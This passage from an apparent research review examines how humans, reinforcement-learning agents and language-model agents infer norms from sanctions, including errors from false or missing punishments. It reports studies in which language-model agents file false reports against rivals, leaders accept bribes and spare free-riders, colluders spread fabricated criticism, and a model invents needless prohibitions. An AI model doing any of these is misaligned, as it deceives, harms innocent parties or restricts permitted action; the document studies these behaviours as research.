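Radkani and Saxe tested this on 100 American adults, who read about unfamiliar acts in invented societies and rated their wrongness from 1 to 7. When participants believed the authority cared about justice, they judged punished acts to be 1.7 points more wrong than unpunished ones. When they believed it did not, the difference was about 0.8 points.

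Participants also used what they knew about an act to judge the authority. If they already knew that the act was seriously harmful, they rated an authority that punished it 2.4 points higher on concern for justice than one that did not punish it. If they knew that the act was harmless, punishing it lowered the authority's rating by 1.2 points.

A simplified example with only two kinds of act and two kinds of sanctioner shows how the inference works. An observer sees someone punish an unfamiliar act. Beforehand, the observer gives a probability of 0.3 that the act is wrong and 0.8 that the sanctioner is fair. A fair sanctioner punishes wrong acts with probability 0.9 and harmless ones with probability 0.05. A biased sanctioner punishes either with probability 0.7. The chance of a sanction is then

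- if the act is wrong: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86
- if the act is harmless: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.18

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the act is wrong rises to

(0.3 × 0.86) / (0.3 × 0.86 + 0.7 × 0.18) = 0.258 / 0.384 ≈ 0.67

The same sanction lowers the probability that the sanctioner is fair from 0.8 to 0.64, because the act was probably harmless to begin with.

Now suppose that the observer had first seen this sanctioner punish an act it knew to be harmless. The probability that the sanctioner is fair would have dropped to 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. The sanctioner would then punish the unfamiliar act with a probability of about 0.74 if the act is wrong and 0.56 if it is harmless. Because these probabilities are close, a sanction is weak evidence and raises the probability that the act is wrong only from 0.3 to about 0.36.

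Observers who start with different opinions of the sanctioner can also reach different conclusions from the same event. Someone who gave the sanctioner only a 0.3 chance of being fair would raise the probability that the act was wrong from 0.3 to 0.39, whereas the more trusting observer would raise it from 0.3 to 0.67. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) found such polarised interpretations in online experiments and showed that they can arise from rational inference. Participants also judged how selfish the authority was and whether it was biased for or against its target, according to MIT's *Learning from punishment*.

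The example suggests a test for artificial learners. The tester shows an agent one punisher that has zapped only offenders and another that has also zapped innocent agents, then has each punisher zap an unfamiliar act. An agent that reasons about sanctioners should become more wary of the act after the reliable punisher's zap than after the other's. A CNM classifier should treat both zaps alike unless it can tell the punishers apart by sight.

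Repeated sanctions also distinguish such learners. If two unconnected sanctioners each punish an act once, and the observer initially trusts both at 0.8, the observer's probability that the act is wrong rises to 0.91. If one sanctioner punishes the act twice, the probability reaches only 0.76, because a biased sanctioner would probably punish it again. A learner that only counts sanctions would respond the same way in both cases.

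Biased sanctioners already occur among language-model agents. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated groups of agents that knew the norms and could report one another for breaking them. Half the agents in each group were models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, or prompted to win at all costs. At first, any report removed its target from the competition. When the fine-tuned agents competed to market products or run chatbots, they filed many false reports against rivals, and reports removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as badly behaved ones.

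In a fishing game, the same fine-tuned agents reported mostly real offenders. Overfishing by others reduced the agents' own catch, so accurate reports served their interests. A sanctioner's reliability can therefore change with its incentives, and accurate reporting in one setting may not predict accurate reporting in another.

Ye and Steinhardt made enforcement more robust by having the mechanism estimate each agent's reliability over time and impose growing penalties for repeated false reports. Their best mechanism removed half as many well-behaved agents as the original one while removing the same share of badly behaved agents. Here the institution tracks the sanctioners' records, which a norm learner without such an institution would have to do itself.

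### People with and without punishment

Experiments on people give some idea of how much compliance to expect when nobody punishes. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, had participants move a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. Participants started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions stated a rule to wait for the green light, but participants could ignore it and earn more. In one series of experiments, each participant faced one of four conditions, with about 500 people in each:

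| Condition | Followed the rule |
|---|---|
| No punishment, nobody else affected | 55% |
| Breaking the rule cancels a $1 donation to charity | 61% |
| Donation at stake, 10% chance of punishment | 62% |
| Donation at stake, 90% chance of punishment | 78% |

Punished participants lost everything they had earned in the task. Suppose a participant would keep 16 units by running the light, if unpunished, and 8 by waiting. Running the light would earn 14.4 units on average under weak punishment and 1.6 under strong punishment, so waiting earns more only under strong punishment. Weak punishment hardly changed behaviour. Strong punishment raised rule-following by 16 percentage points, so most of the compliance under strong punishment was also present without punishment.

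Some rule-following did not depend on other people's opinions or behaviour. Gächter and colleagues asked other participants whether they would follow the rule if various shares of people followed it or disapproved of breaking it. With no punishment or donation at stake, about 27 per cent said they would follow it whatever the share. About 6 per cent would always break it, even under strong punishment.

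Many of the rest were influenced by other people's conduct. In a separate experiment without punishment, 77 per cent of participants followed the rule when they saw nobody else, but only 55 per cent did after watching six others break it. Removing the sanctioners' power to punish could therefore reduce a group's compliance in two stages. Those who had complied only to avoid punishment would stop first, and others would stop after seeing them break the rule.

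The comparison with artificial agents has limits. Gächter and colleagues told participants the rule, so nobody had to infer it from sanctions, and a computer program delivered the punishments, so no sanctioner's identity or motives could matter. Each participant also faced only one level of punishment, so the results show how people who never faced punishment differed from people who did, not how someone used to strong punishment would behave after it stopped.

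## False and missing sanctions during learning

The tests described so far mostly change what a trained agent sees or which sanctioners it meets. An experimenter can also introduce errors into the sanctions while agents are still learning from them. This tests whether agents can learn a group's norm from unreliable evidence, and how many errors it takes before they learn a different one.

### Kinds of error

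False sanctions punish compliant conduct and missing ones spare violations, judged by the norm the group had before the errors began.

Errors are uniform if their cause does not depend on the target's conduct. For example, a faulty beam might go off in one in ten encounters when its owner had decided not to fire. It would hit violators and compliant agents at the same rate, but only the hits on compliant agents would be false sanctions. A beam that jams one time in ten, whoever the target is, produces uniform missing sanctions. Targeted errors depend on what the other agent did or who it is, as when agents zap red planters out of rivalry or overlook free-riding by their allies.

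Many sanctioning errors in real groups probably fall on particular kinds of people rather than at random. Many sanctions stem from mistakes, delayed reactions or revenge, according to a paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). Delayed sanctions tend to fall on people who have since begun to comply, and vengeful ones on people who enforced the norm.

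The experimenter can corrupt either the sanctions themselves or only the record of them. A false zap freezes its target, so it affects the target's policy as well as everyone's classifier. A false entry, which records a zap that never happened, affects only the classifiers.

An experiment that corrupts both the record of agents' actions and the actions themselves is hard to interpret. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of language-model agents play a Stag Hunt, in which hunting the stag succeeds only if enough players do it. A program inverted some of the players' choices, both in the public transcript and in the game itself. As it inverted more of them, honest agents chose the stag less often. The success rate also fell sharply, but most of that fall occurred because the program had directly changed the actions that determined whether the hunt succeeded.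 Changing only the transcript would have isolated the agents' response to false information.

### What the classifier learns from a corrupted record

How easily false sanctions mislead a CNM classifier depends on how its training loss weights zaps and non-zaps. Vinitsky and colleagues give a loss in their main text that weights all sanctioning opportunities equally, but their appendix describes a balanced version. This version samples 32 opportunities that ended in a zap and 1,024 that did not from each batch of experience, averages the loss over each group, and adds the two averages. One sampled zap therefore counts as much as 32 sampled non-zaps.

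Vinitsky and colleagues do not analyse how this affects a corrupted record, but the effect follows from the two losses. Let s be the share of opportunities in a given context that end in a zap, and S the share across all contexts. Under the unweighted loss, the best prediction for the context is s, so the classifier disapproves if s is at least one half.

Under the balanced loss, what matters is whether the context is more common among zaps or among non-zaps. If it makes up a share f of all opportunities, it makes up fs/S of the zaps and f(1 − s)/(1 − S) of the non-zaps. The prediction with the lowest loss is

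Ψ = (s/S) / [s/S + (1 − s)/(1 − S)]

This is at least one half when s/S ≥ (1 − s)/(1 − S), which simplifies to s ≥ S. The ideal classifier therefore outputs disapproval for whatever the group punishes at least as often as average, even if the group rarely punishes it. The derivation assumes ample data, stable sanction rates, and a classifier flexible enough to make a separate prediction for each context.

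Suppose agents zap red planters in 2 per cent of encounters and grey free-riders in 6 per cent, and the two are equally common. The average rate is 4 per cent, so the balanced classifier labels red planters as approved and grey free-riders as disapproved. The unweighted classifier would label both as approved, so a CNM agent would lose pseudoreward for any zap.

Suppose a uniform fault adds a zap to a share e of the encounters that had none. Each context's rate changes from s to e + (1 − e)s, and the average changes by the same formula, so a context that was above average stays above it. If a uniform fault instead removes a share m of all zaps, it multiplies every rate and the average by 1 − m, which also preserves their order. Uniform errors of either kind therefore leave the ideal verdict unchanged, unless they are so severe that every encounter or none ends in a zap.

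Targeted errors can reverse it:

| Error | Red rate | Grey rate | Average | Classifier disapproves of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 6% | 4% | Grey |
| Uniform false zaps in 10% of remaining encounters | 11.8% | 15.4% | 13.6% | Grey |
| Half of all zaps missing | 1% | 3% | 2% | Grey |
| False zaps on red in 10% of remaining encounters | 11.8% | 6% | 8.9% | Red |
| Three quarters of zaps on grey missing | 2% | 1.5% | 1.75% | Red |

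If the only false zaps are on red planters, the classifier starts to label free-riding as approved, even though agents zap free-riders as often as before. This happens when false zaps reach about 4.1 per cent of the remaining encounters with red planters, because that raises the red rate to 6 per cent. If sanctions are missing instead, the classifier starts to label red planting as disapproved once more than two thirds of the zaps on free-riders disappear, even though agents treat red planters the same as before.

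The unweighted classifier would disapprove of red planters only if false zaps reached about 49 per cent of the remaining encounters. But uniform errors can change its classifications. If agents zap a type of conduct in 60 per cent of encounters and one zap in five goes missing, the recorded rate drops to 48 per cent and the classifier approves of that conduct.

Research on learning from mislabelled data reaches similar conclusions about balanced errors. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) considers data in which some positive examples are mixed in with the negative ones and vice versa. It proves that the balanced loss on the corrupted data equals the balanced loss on clean data multiplied by a constant, plus an extra term. If the loss just counts mistakes, the extra term is also constant, so the same classifier is best for both sets of data as long as the examples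 labelled positive still contain a larger share of true positives than those labelled negative. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) credits Menon and colleagues with proving that, among measures based on the two error rates, only the balanced error has this property at every noise level. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) also describes a more general case, which includes targeted sanctions, where the chance of a wrong label depends on the example.

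The CNM classifier is trained with cross-entropy loss, which depends on the predicted probabilities, not just on which predictions are wrong, so uniform errors can still affect its confidence. In the example, the ideal classifier gives red planters a probability of 0.33 and free-riders 0.61. The uniform false zaps move these to 0.46 and 0.54. Both remain on the correct side of one half, but a classifier with limited data could now easily get one wrong. Losing half of all zaps hardly changes the ideal probabilities, but it leaves fewer examples of punishment to learn from.

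The example is also probably easier to corrupt than the populations of Vinitsky and colleagues were. With rates of 2 and 6 per cent, even the ideal classifier has a balanced accuracy of only 0.63, whereas theirs exceeded 0.9 in trial runs. In an invented group closer to that figure, violators might appear in 10 per cent of encounters and be zapped in half of those, while compliant agents are zapped in 0.5 per cent of theirs. The ideal classifier's balanced accuracy would then be 0.93, and false zaps spread over all the compliant agents would have to reach about half of their encounters before the classifier predicted disapproval of them.

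A minority of compliant agents would be much more vulnerable. If one harmless kind of conduct accounts for 5 per cent of all encounters in this group, false zaps in 5.2 per cent of the encounters involving it are enough to make the classifier disapprove of it. The conduct only has to be punished more often than the average, which is below 6 per cent, and not as often as real violations. The classifier would still disapprove of the real violators, so a researcher who checked only those verdicts would miss the mistake.

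### How a wrong verdict becomes a norm

A classifier's wrong verdict changes the pseudoreward an agent gets for punishing. In the berry game, an agent loses 0.4 for zapping a red planter while its classifier labels red planting as approved, and gains 0.2 once the label changes to disapproved. For zapping a grey free-rider, a gain of 0.2 becomes a loss of 0.4. As agents learn to follow these incentives, they zap red planters more and free-riders less. These new zaps are sincere, and they are added to the record that every classifier learns from.

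This feedback can keep the new norm in place after the errors stop. Suppose that the agents' own zapping has shifted to 5 per cent for red planters and 3 per cent for free-riders when the experimenter stops adding false zaps. The rate for red planters is above the 4 per cent average, so the classifiers keep classifying red planting as disapproved, and the pseudoreward keeps encouraging the zaps that support this classification. If the experimenter had stopped before the agents changed their behaviour, the rates would have returned to 2 and 6 per cent, and further training would have restored the original classification. An experiment should therefore stop the errors at different times in different populations and observe whether the old norm returns.

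The results would also depend on when the classifiers stop learning. Vinitsky and colleagues froze them after 100 million steps in the berry game and 50 million in the cleaning game. False entries added after that point cannot change the classifiers' verdicts, although false zaps still hurt their targets. But if a classifier has already learned a wrong verdict, freezing the classifier makes that verdict permanent, and agents continue to earn pseudoreward for acting on it.

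A researcher can measure the effect of the errors without the feedback by letting the classifiers learn from the record without letting them influence the agents. Vinitsky and colleagues included such a condition when they measured balanced accuracy. If false entries reverse the verdict in this condition too, they are enough to do so without the feedback. If the verdict reverses only when the classifiers influence behaviour, the agents' response to the errors must have contributed.

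### Continued learning and private sanctions

In the cleaning game, Vinitsky and colleagues tested variants of the CNM with ten seeds each. When they never froze the classifier, collective return rose sharply early in training and then quickly declined. They offer two possible explanations but could not establish the cause.

False sanctions can mislead the classifier. Agents stop free-riding early in training. If they do not also reduce their zapping soon enough, random exploratory zaps keep hitting cooperating agents, and the classifier learns to recommend punishing cooperation.

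The balanced loss could make this problem worse, because its threshold is the average zap rate, which falls as violations disappear. Unless agents zap every group at the same rate, some group is always above the threshold. Suppose half of all encounters involve free-riders, whom agents zap 6 per cent of the time. A quarter involve cleaners near apples, zapped 2 per cent of the time, and a quarter involve cleaners elsewhere, zapped 1 per cent of the time. The average is 3.75 per cent, so the ideal classifier approves of both groups of cleaners. If the free-riders all start cleaning and the cleaners remain evenly divided between the two places, the average drops to 1.5 per cent. The classifier then disapproves of cleaners near apples, although agents still zap them 2 per cent of the time.

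Vinitsky and colleagues' other explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once agents stop free-riding, the classifier no longer receives examples of it and may lose what it learned about the group's disapproval, so free-riding can return.

A researcher could distinguish forgetting from false sanctions or a falling threshold by testing the late-training classifier on images saved early in training. If it now labels free-riders as approved, it has forgotten the norm. If it still labels them as disapproved but also labels cleaners that way, the other causes are more likely. Adding old examples back into the training data would be less informative, because it would both retrain the classifier on free-riding and keep the average sanction rate high.

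In another variant, each classifier learned only from sanctions its own agent had observed. Collective return was higher than without a classifier, but lower than with public sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that each classifier had far fewer examples, which may have made the norm noisier and harder to learn.

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, studied a similar question using reputations. Agents form opinions of others from what they see, then average them with the opinions of agents within a certain distance. A distance of zero keeps opinions private, and an infinite distance shares them with the whole population. In Harvest, a game in which agents can exhaust the apples they live on, sharing opinions increased rewards and led to more peaceful and sustainable behaviour. The agents judged what they saw by a fixed rule, and Wu and Silva did not plant errors in the experiments.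 They warn, however, that sharing can lead a population to agree on an inaccurate assessment.

By pooling many agents' observations, a public record therefore helps a classifier average out random mistakes but not targeted errors. Targeted errors remain in the average however much data the agents collect, and every classifier that uses the record gets the same false entries.

### Experiments with unreliable records

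No experiment published since 2025 appears to have added errors to the sanction record of a CNM population, so the thresholds derived above remain predictions. The closest experiments let agents fabricate reputations or reports, or buy exemption from punishment.

In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents in a donation game, where a donor can give up 0.3 points to give another agent 0.5. The agents learned to rate one another and to act on the ratings, which they shared with their neighbours in a network. They cooperated 72.6 per cent of the time when ratings were shared truthfully, but only 47 per cent in a preliminary experiment where they could manipulate the ratings they shared.

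That is a large drop, but cooperation in this system is also sensitive to the starting ratings, even without lies. Ratings normally started at zero. When Song and colleagues started them at random values instead, cooperation was 48 per cent, and when all ratings started at the maximum, it was only 38 per cent. Manipulation thus reduced cooperation about as much as changing the starting ratings did. Repeating the experiment with several starting points would show how much of the drop the lies cause.

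Agents can resist false reports if they have independent evidence. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that publicly described how others had treated them. It added two colluders that never cooperated but praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most of the eight models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. Capable agents compared public reports with their own experience, discounted the fabricated criticism and cooperated less with the colluders.

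These reports contained more information than a CNM record does. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a signal of 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents shared a convention about what the numbers meant. Even with a convention, several models did worse than with full messages. A CNM record also has a binary label, with an image but no reason for the zap. A classifier trained on such records has less evidence for recognising a false one.

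An institution can also filter reports before acting on them. In the simulations of Ye and Steinhardt, the mechanism that performed most consistently gave each agent a reliability score based on its v valid reports and f false ones:

reliability = (2 + v) / [3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)]

Every agent starts at 2/3. With k = 3, one false report lowers the score to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6. An agent then needs 18 valid reports to return to 2/3, compared with six after a single false report. The growing penalty prevents an agent from keeping a good score by mixing true and false reports.

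Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by how well it removed norm-breaking agents while sparing the others, with 1 representing random removal. The table shows the results for groups in which half the agents were the fine-tuned models:

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check every report and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
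| Reliability scores with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters did worse than random in the chatbot competition. Well-behaved agents sometimes filed inaccurate reports by mistake, and the mechanism punished these agents as harshly as those that lied repeatedly.

A CNM classifier could likewise give less weight to zaps from unreliable punishers, but it would need a way to identify false zaps. Ye and Steinhardt could use a language model to check reports against written rules, but a group whose norm emerges from its own sanctions has no such rules. The group could compare each agent's zaps with those of the majority, but this would also give less weight to the first agents to enforce a new norm.

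Missing sanctions can be as selective as false ones. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games in which five language-model agents could contribute to a shared fund over 15 rounds. One agent, the leader, could fine the others. In some games, the other members could also offer the leader payments, and the leader could accept a payment and still impose a fine.

When the agents were GPT-5.6 Luna and the leader had no duty to the group, free-riders who made no offer were fined an average of 7.7 points, compared with 1.8 for those who made one. Instructing the leader to put the group's earnings first lowered these averages to 2.3 and 0.7. Members chose whether to make an offer and could attach a message, so the payment may not explain the whole gap. Free-riders who escaped a fine after an offer usually did the same in the next round.

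Letting members pay leaders who had no duty to the group reduced members' contributions by 16.5 per cent when past conduct was private and by 39.3 per cent when everyone could see past contributions, offers and fines. Baltaji and Varshney also added a scripted player that never contributed and offered the leader one point per round. In the GPT-5.6 Luna groups, earnings fell by more than the loss of that player's contributions would explain, and this extra loss was larger when the history was public, under every type of leader.

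In the cleaning game, public sanctions improved results, whereas here a public history made a corrupted institution more damaging. Members may have learned from the history that free-riders could avoid fines. But the history also showed them how little others contributed, which could have discouraged them even under a fair leader. Publishing only the fines in some games and only the contributions in others would help separate these effects.

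In Claude Haiku 5.5 groups, leaders' resistance to bribes did not by itself make their punishment effective. Members rarely offered payments, and leaders tended to impose heavier fines on those who did. Yet under leaders with no duty to the group, allowing payments reduced contributions by 16.1 per cent with a private history and increased average fines by 25.6 per cent. These leaders also raised fines for members who had offered nothing.

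Wrong information may do more harm than missing information. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) compares several kinds of error in a theoretical model where people help those with good reputations. Adding punishment is effective when reputations fade to "unknown", but not when errors randomly reset them to good or bad. A CNM record cannot leave a case "unknown", because it counts every failure to punish as approval.

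Some errors may help a group cooperate. *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (Anagnou, Salge and Lewis, 2025) models a population in which monitors punish members who do not contribute. With three monitors among 20 agents, a free-rider can expect to lose 0.75 points, which is less than the 1 point it would lose by contributing. An agent that overestimates the risk by half expects to lose 1.125 points, so it expects to do better by contributing. In the simulations, random errors in perceived risk greatly reduced the number of cooperators needed to establish an institution, even though overestimates and underestimates were equally likely.

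These errors affect how much punishment agents expect but not which conduct they think the group punishes, because every agent in the model knows that monitors punish free-riding. False sanctions in a CNM population could affect both, making agents more cautious about being zapped while teaching them to punish the wrong conduct. An experiment should therefore measure compliance and the classifiers' outputs separately, because a rise in cooperation could hide a change in what the agents disapprove of.

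## Language-model agents that must infer a norm from sanctions

A CNM agent's classifier outputs only a probability, so researchers have to work out what that probability depends on. A language-model agent can also write down its guess at the rule the group enforces, and researchers can compare that guess with the real rule and with the agent's behavior. Its network usually stays fixed while it learns a new group's norm, so it can learn the norm only from the text and images in its prompt.

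NormGym, the environment of Li and colleagues, tests whether these agents can work out a norm they could not have known beforehand.

### A newcomer with 200 steps to learn

The newcomer enters a simulated café, a grid shared by six to ten agents. It has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving through one of three doors. At each step it moves one cell or waits. It earns 10 points for each goal. It loses 0.1 points per step, 5 for a collision and 20 for breaking the norm, so a single violation cancels the reward for both goals.

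One of 50 arbitrary "silly" norms applies to everyone. It may forbid the bottom door, allow movement only on even-numbered turns, require a queue that bends to the left, or assign each door to agents with a certain shirt colour. The other agents are scripted, and all but one obey the norm. The exception ignores the norm when planning its routes, so the newcomer can observe violations, each followed by a red X on the offender.

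During 200 learning steps, the newcomer writes down its best guess at the norm, which Li and colleagues call its belief, and how confident it is. They then freeze the last belief and give it to the model in six test episodes per norm, three in the café and three in another place, such as a bank or library. In every test, the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without a violation, so an agent can't succeed by standing still.

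These are the joint success rates in the café, in per cent:

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best human performance, 25 norms | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

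Coordination norms set the shape of a queue, and allocation norms determine who may use shared seats, doors or areas. Scores were somewhat lower in the unfamiliar places, at 51.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 40.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these results do not show what the best current models can do.

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not finding the norm rather than from being unable to follow it. The human score is harder to compare with the models' scores because it includes only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, an average of four attempts per norm. Li and colleagues reported the best attempt to check that people could solve the tasks, and a typical person may score lower.

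Li and colleagues also trained reinforcement-learning agents, with a separate network for each norm and a million steps of experience. The agents reached joint success of only 8.0 or 12.7 per cent, depending on the network design. Without penalties for violations and collisions, they completed nearly all their goals in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, they waited on about 55 per cent of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they waited the whole time. An agent can avoid punishment by waiting, without learning which acts are punished.

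### A habit that nobody punishes

Since most of the scripted background agents obey the norm, a newcomer could do well by copying them. To test for copying, Li and colleagues gave these agents a habit that was unrelated to the norm and never led to a sanction. They used eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100 per cent both in the café and elsewhere. When the norm concerned how agents move, all the background agents left by the same door. When it concerned places or shared resources, they alternated throughout between moving for one step and waiting for one step.

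GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and never named the habit as the norm. It scored lower on the other two, which each forbid a door. When the bottom door was forbidden, the model interpreted the agents' pauses as queueing and giving way, and missed the restriction. Li and colleagues report that the other failure was different but do not describe it.

This test separates common behaviour from sanctioned behaviour. The model mostly distinguished the two, unlike Wynn and colleagues' agents, which copied their companions' unpunished quirks. But every violation received a red X and no innocent act did, so the test does not separate sanctions from the conduct they punish.

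Chance may also explain part of the drop. A model with a true success rate of 90 per cent on a norm would fail at least one of six episodes 47 per cent of the time, even with no new habit to distract it. Li and colleagues report no repeat without the habit. The perfect scores do not rule out that a newcomer copied the pauses, because pausing breaks none of the access or allocation norms and an episode allows 100 steps. Counting how often the newcomer waits would be a more sensitive test of copying.

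Models that found the right norm often added others. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol divide each final belief into separate rules and compare them with the real norm. Of the rules that Claude Opus 5 wrote, 43 per cent were spurious, meaning that the norm neither stated nor implied them, and 29 per cent repeated the task instructions. Of the rules in GPT-5.6 Sol's own beliefs, 34 per cent were correct or partly correct. In one café with a queue that had to bend left, Claude Opus 5 described the queue correctly but also invented a required exit route and several areas to keep out of.

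Claude Opus 5 had the highest joint success despite these invented prohibitions, probably because false prohibitions have little effect on the score in NormGym. Avoiding a harmless area might add a few steps, each of which lowers the score by 0.1 points, while one violation lowers it as much as 200 steps. A cautious agent therefore does well, even if it wrongly believes that half the café is off limits.

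Such an agent has not learned the norm correctly, and if it could sanction others, it would punish innocent agents. A tester could detect the mistake by placing the shortest permitted route through an area the agent wrongly avoids and recording whether the agent takes a detour.

### Whose sanctions a model learns from

Li and colleagues conclude that models learn mainly from their own violations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each of the newcomer's beliefs from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the norm. These scores improved most after the newcomer broke the norm itself, less after it saw others break it, and hardly at all after it saw others comply.

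In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six cells of an agent from another group. It kept this belief even though other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty between steps 40 and 96, and revised it only after one of its own moves drew a penalty.

In NormGym every violation leads to a sanction, so one unpunished move was enough to refute the model's belief. Even if the model had assumed that the group overlooks nine violations in ten, the chance of 173 unpunished violations in a row would have been 0.9^173, or about one in 80 million.

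However, the newcomer learns about its own sanctions and other agents' sanctions in different ways, which could explain much of the difference. When it breaks the norm, its prompt includes a line of text about the violation. The event then stays in its written memory, which covers the last ten steps and up to five older steps on which it was penalised. When another agent breaks the norm, the newcomer sees only a red X in the current image, which is replaced at the next step. The written memory lists the other agents' past positions but not their sanctions, so the newcomer has no record of the X unless it mentioned it in its own reasoning, which the memory keeps for a while.

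The main text of the NormGym paper mentions "a persistent record of observed violations", but the prompt template in its appendix lists only the newcomer's own violations. The model could just as easily miss the 173 unpunished moves, because to notice them it had to see in each image that no X had appeared and recognise the agents' groups from their shirt colours. People who used the same interface mostly reported learning by watching others, or from both that and their own experience, but people can remember earlier images.

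The newcomer's own violations may also be more informative than other agents' violations. It chooses its moves based on its current belief, so a penalty suggests that the belief is wrong or incomplete. Another agent's violation may be what the belief already predicts, so the newcomer would have nothing to correct.

The figure for compliant behaviour is low partly because the gain is averaged over so many steps. A belief can improve by at most six points, and somebody complies on almost every one of the 200 steps. Even if watching others comply taught the model the whole norm, the average gain would be at most about 0.03 points per step.

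A replay experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would take a recorded episode and independently vary who commits the violation (the newcomer or another agent) and how it is shown (as lasting text or as a brief mark in an image). If the model learned as much from other agents' violations as from its own when both were in the text, the form of the information would explain the original difference. Any remaining difference would be better evidence that models neglect what happens to others.

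One of Li and colleagues' training experiments suggests that models can make some use of sanctions on other agents. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to judge whether another agent's proposed move would break the norm, given the history of the episode and its sanctions. Scripted agents produced all the episodes, so the model had no violations of its own to learn from. Its accuracy on norms that were not in its training data rose from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Some of this gain may have come from learning where violations usually happen, such as at doors, without learning which door the norm forbids.

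The same training left the model's joint success in NormGym at zero. The model completed only 23.5 per cent of its goals, the same as before training, so this result does not show that it knew the norms and ignored them. Training on both judging and acting raised joint success to 13.7 per cent, but the model still hardly revised its beliefs after seeing others' violations.

### Adding false sanctions to NormGym

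Because NormGym marks only real violators, a newcomer that takes every X as proof of wrongdoing is always right.

To complete the test, researchers could mark some innocent agents during the learning phase. Suppose the norm forbids the bottom door, and 40 agents leave by the left door and five by the bottom one. The program marks all five agents that use the bottom door and two of the 40 that use the left. A newcomer that compares how often users of each door are marked should conclude that only the bottom door is forbidden, because the rate is 100 per cent for the bottom door and 5 per cent for the left. A newcomer that treats every mark as proof of a violation would avoid both doors.

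In a harder version, the program marks five agents at each door. A newcomer that only counts marks could not tell the doors apart, but one that also counts unpunished exits would compare punishment rates of 100 per cent and 12.5 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol might find this difficult, since it failed to use 173 unpunished moves as evidence. Researchers could also omit some of the marks at the bottom door to test how the newcomer handles missing sanctions.

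The prompt would have to change first. It currently tells the newcomer that a red cross means the agent "violated the social norm", so a model that treated a falsely marked agent as a violator would only be following its instructions. The new prompt could say instead that a cross means somebody penalised the agent.

Researchers could also test the newcomer's reaction to marks after fixing its belief. In the existing tests, every background agent follows the norm, so the newcomer never sees an X on anyone else. Just before the newcomer chooses an exit, the program could mark an agent that leaves by a permitted door. If the newcomer's written belief correctly permits that door but it now chooses another, its behaviour depends on the mark as well as the belief. Repeating the test with a mark of another shape and colour would show whether any unusual symbol has the same effect.

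False marks are easier to interpret here than in a CNM population because NormGym's scripted agents ignore them, so the marks can't spread into a new norm.

### Sanctions in a group chat

In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski test language models with less explicit sanctions. The tested model joins a group chat with three or four members played by another model, Gemini 3 Flash. The members share a hidden norm, such as answering factual questions in one line or responding to bad news with dark jokes. If the tested model breaks the norm, they may criticise it openly, post disapproving emoji, mimic its message, make an oblique remark, change the subject or ignore it. Six models each took part in 1,000 chats of up to eight turns.

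Gemini 3 Flash also identified violations, sanctions and repairs in the transcripts. A repair could be an apology, a retraction, a change of style or any other way of backing down within three turns of the sanction. Claude Opus 4.7 made repairs after 84.3 per cent of sanctions and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 79.7 per cent. The four open-weight models ranged from 57.6 to 71.9 per cent. Open criticism led to a repair in 80.4 per cent of cases, and mockery did so in 61.4 per cent.

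These rates do not show that the sanctions caused the repairs. The members responded with some kind of sanction in more than 99 per cent of the chats where a violation occurred. Anagnou and Salge's test for social maintenance would require a condition without sanctions. *SCENE* has no such condition, so its results cannot show how often the models would have changed their behaviour anyway.

In one published transcript, Claude Opus 4.7 plays an engineer, Julian, in a chat where colleagues keep their answers short. After Julian gives a longer explanation, a colleague says she is about to run some tests. The judging model counts this as ignoring him, and counts his next message, a single sentence, as a repair. But a busy colleague with no objection to the explanation might have written the same thing, and Julian's next message might have been short anyway. A comparison group in which someone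 gives the long message a friendly reply would help show whether being ignored led him to write a shorter one.

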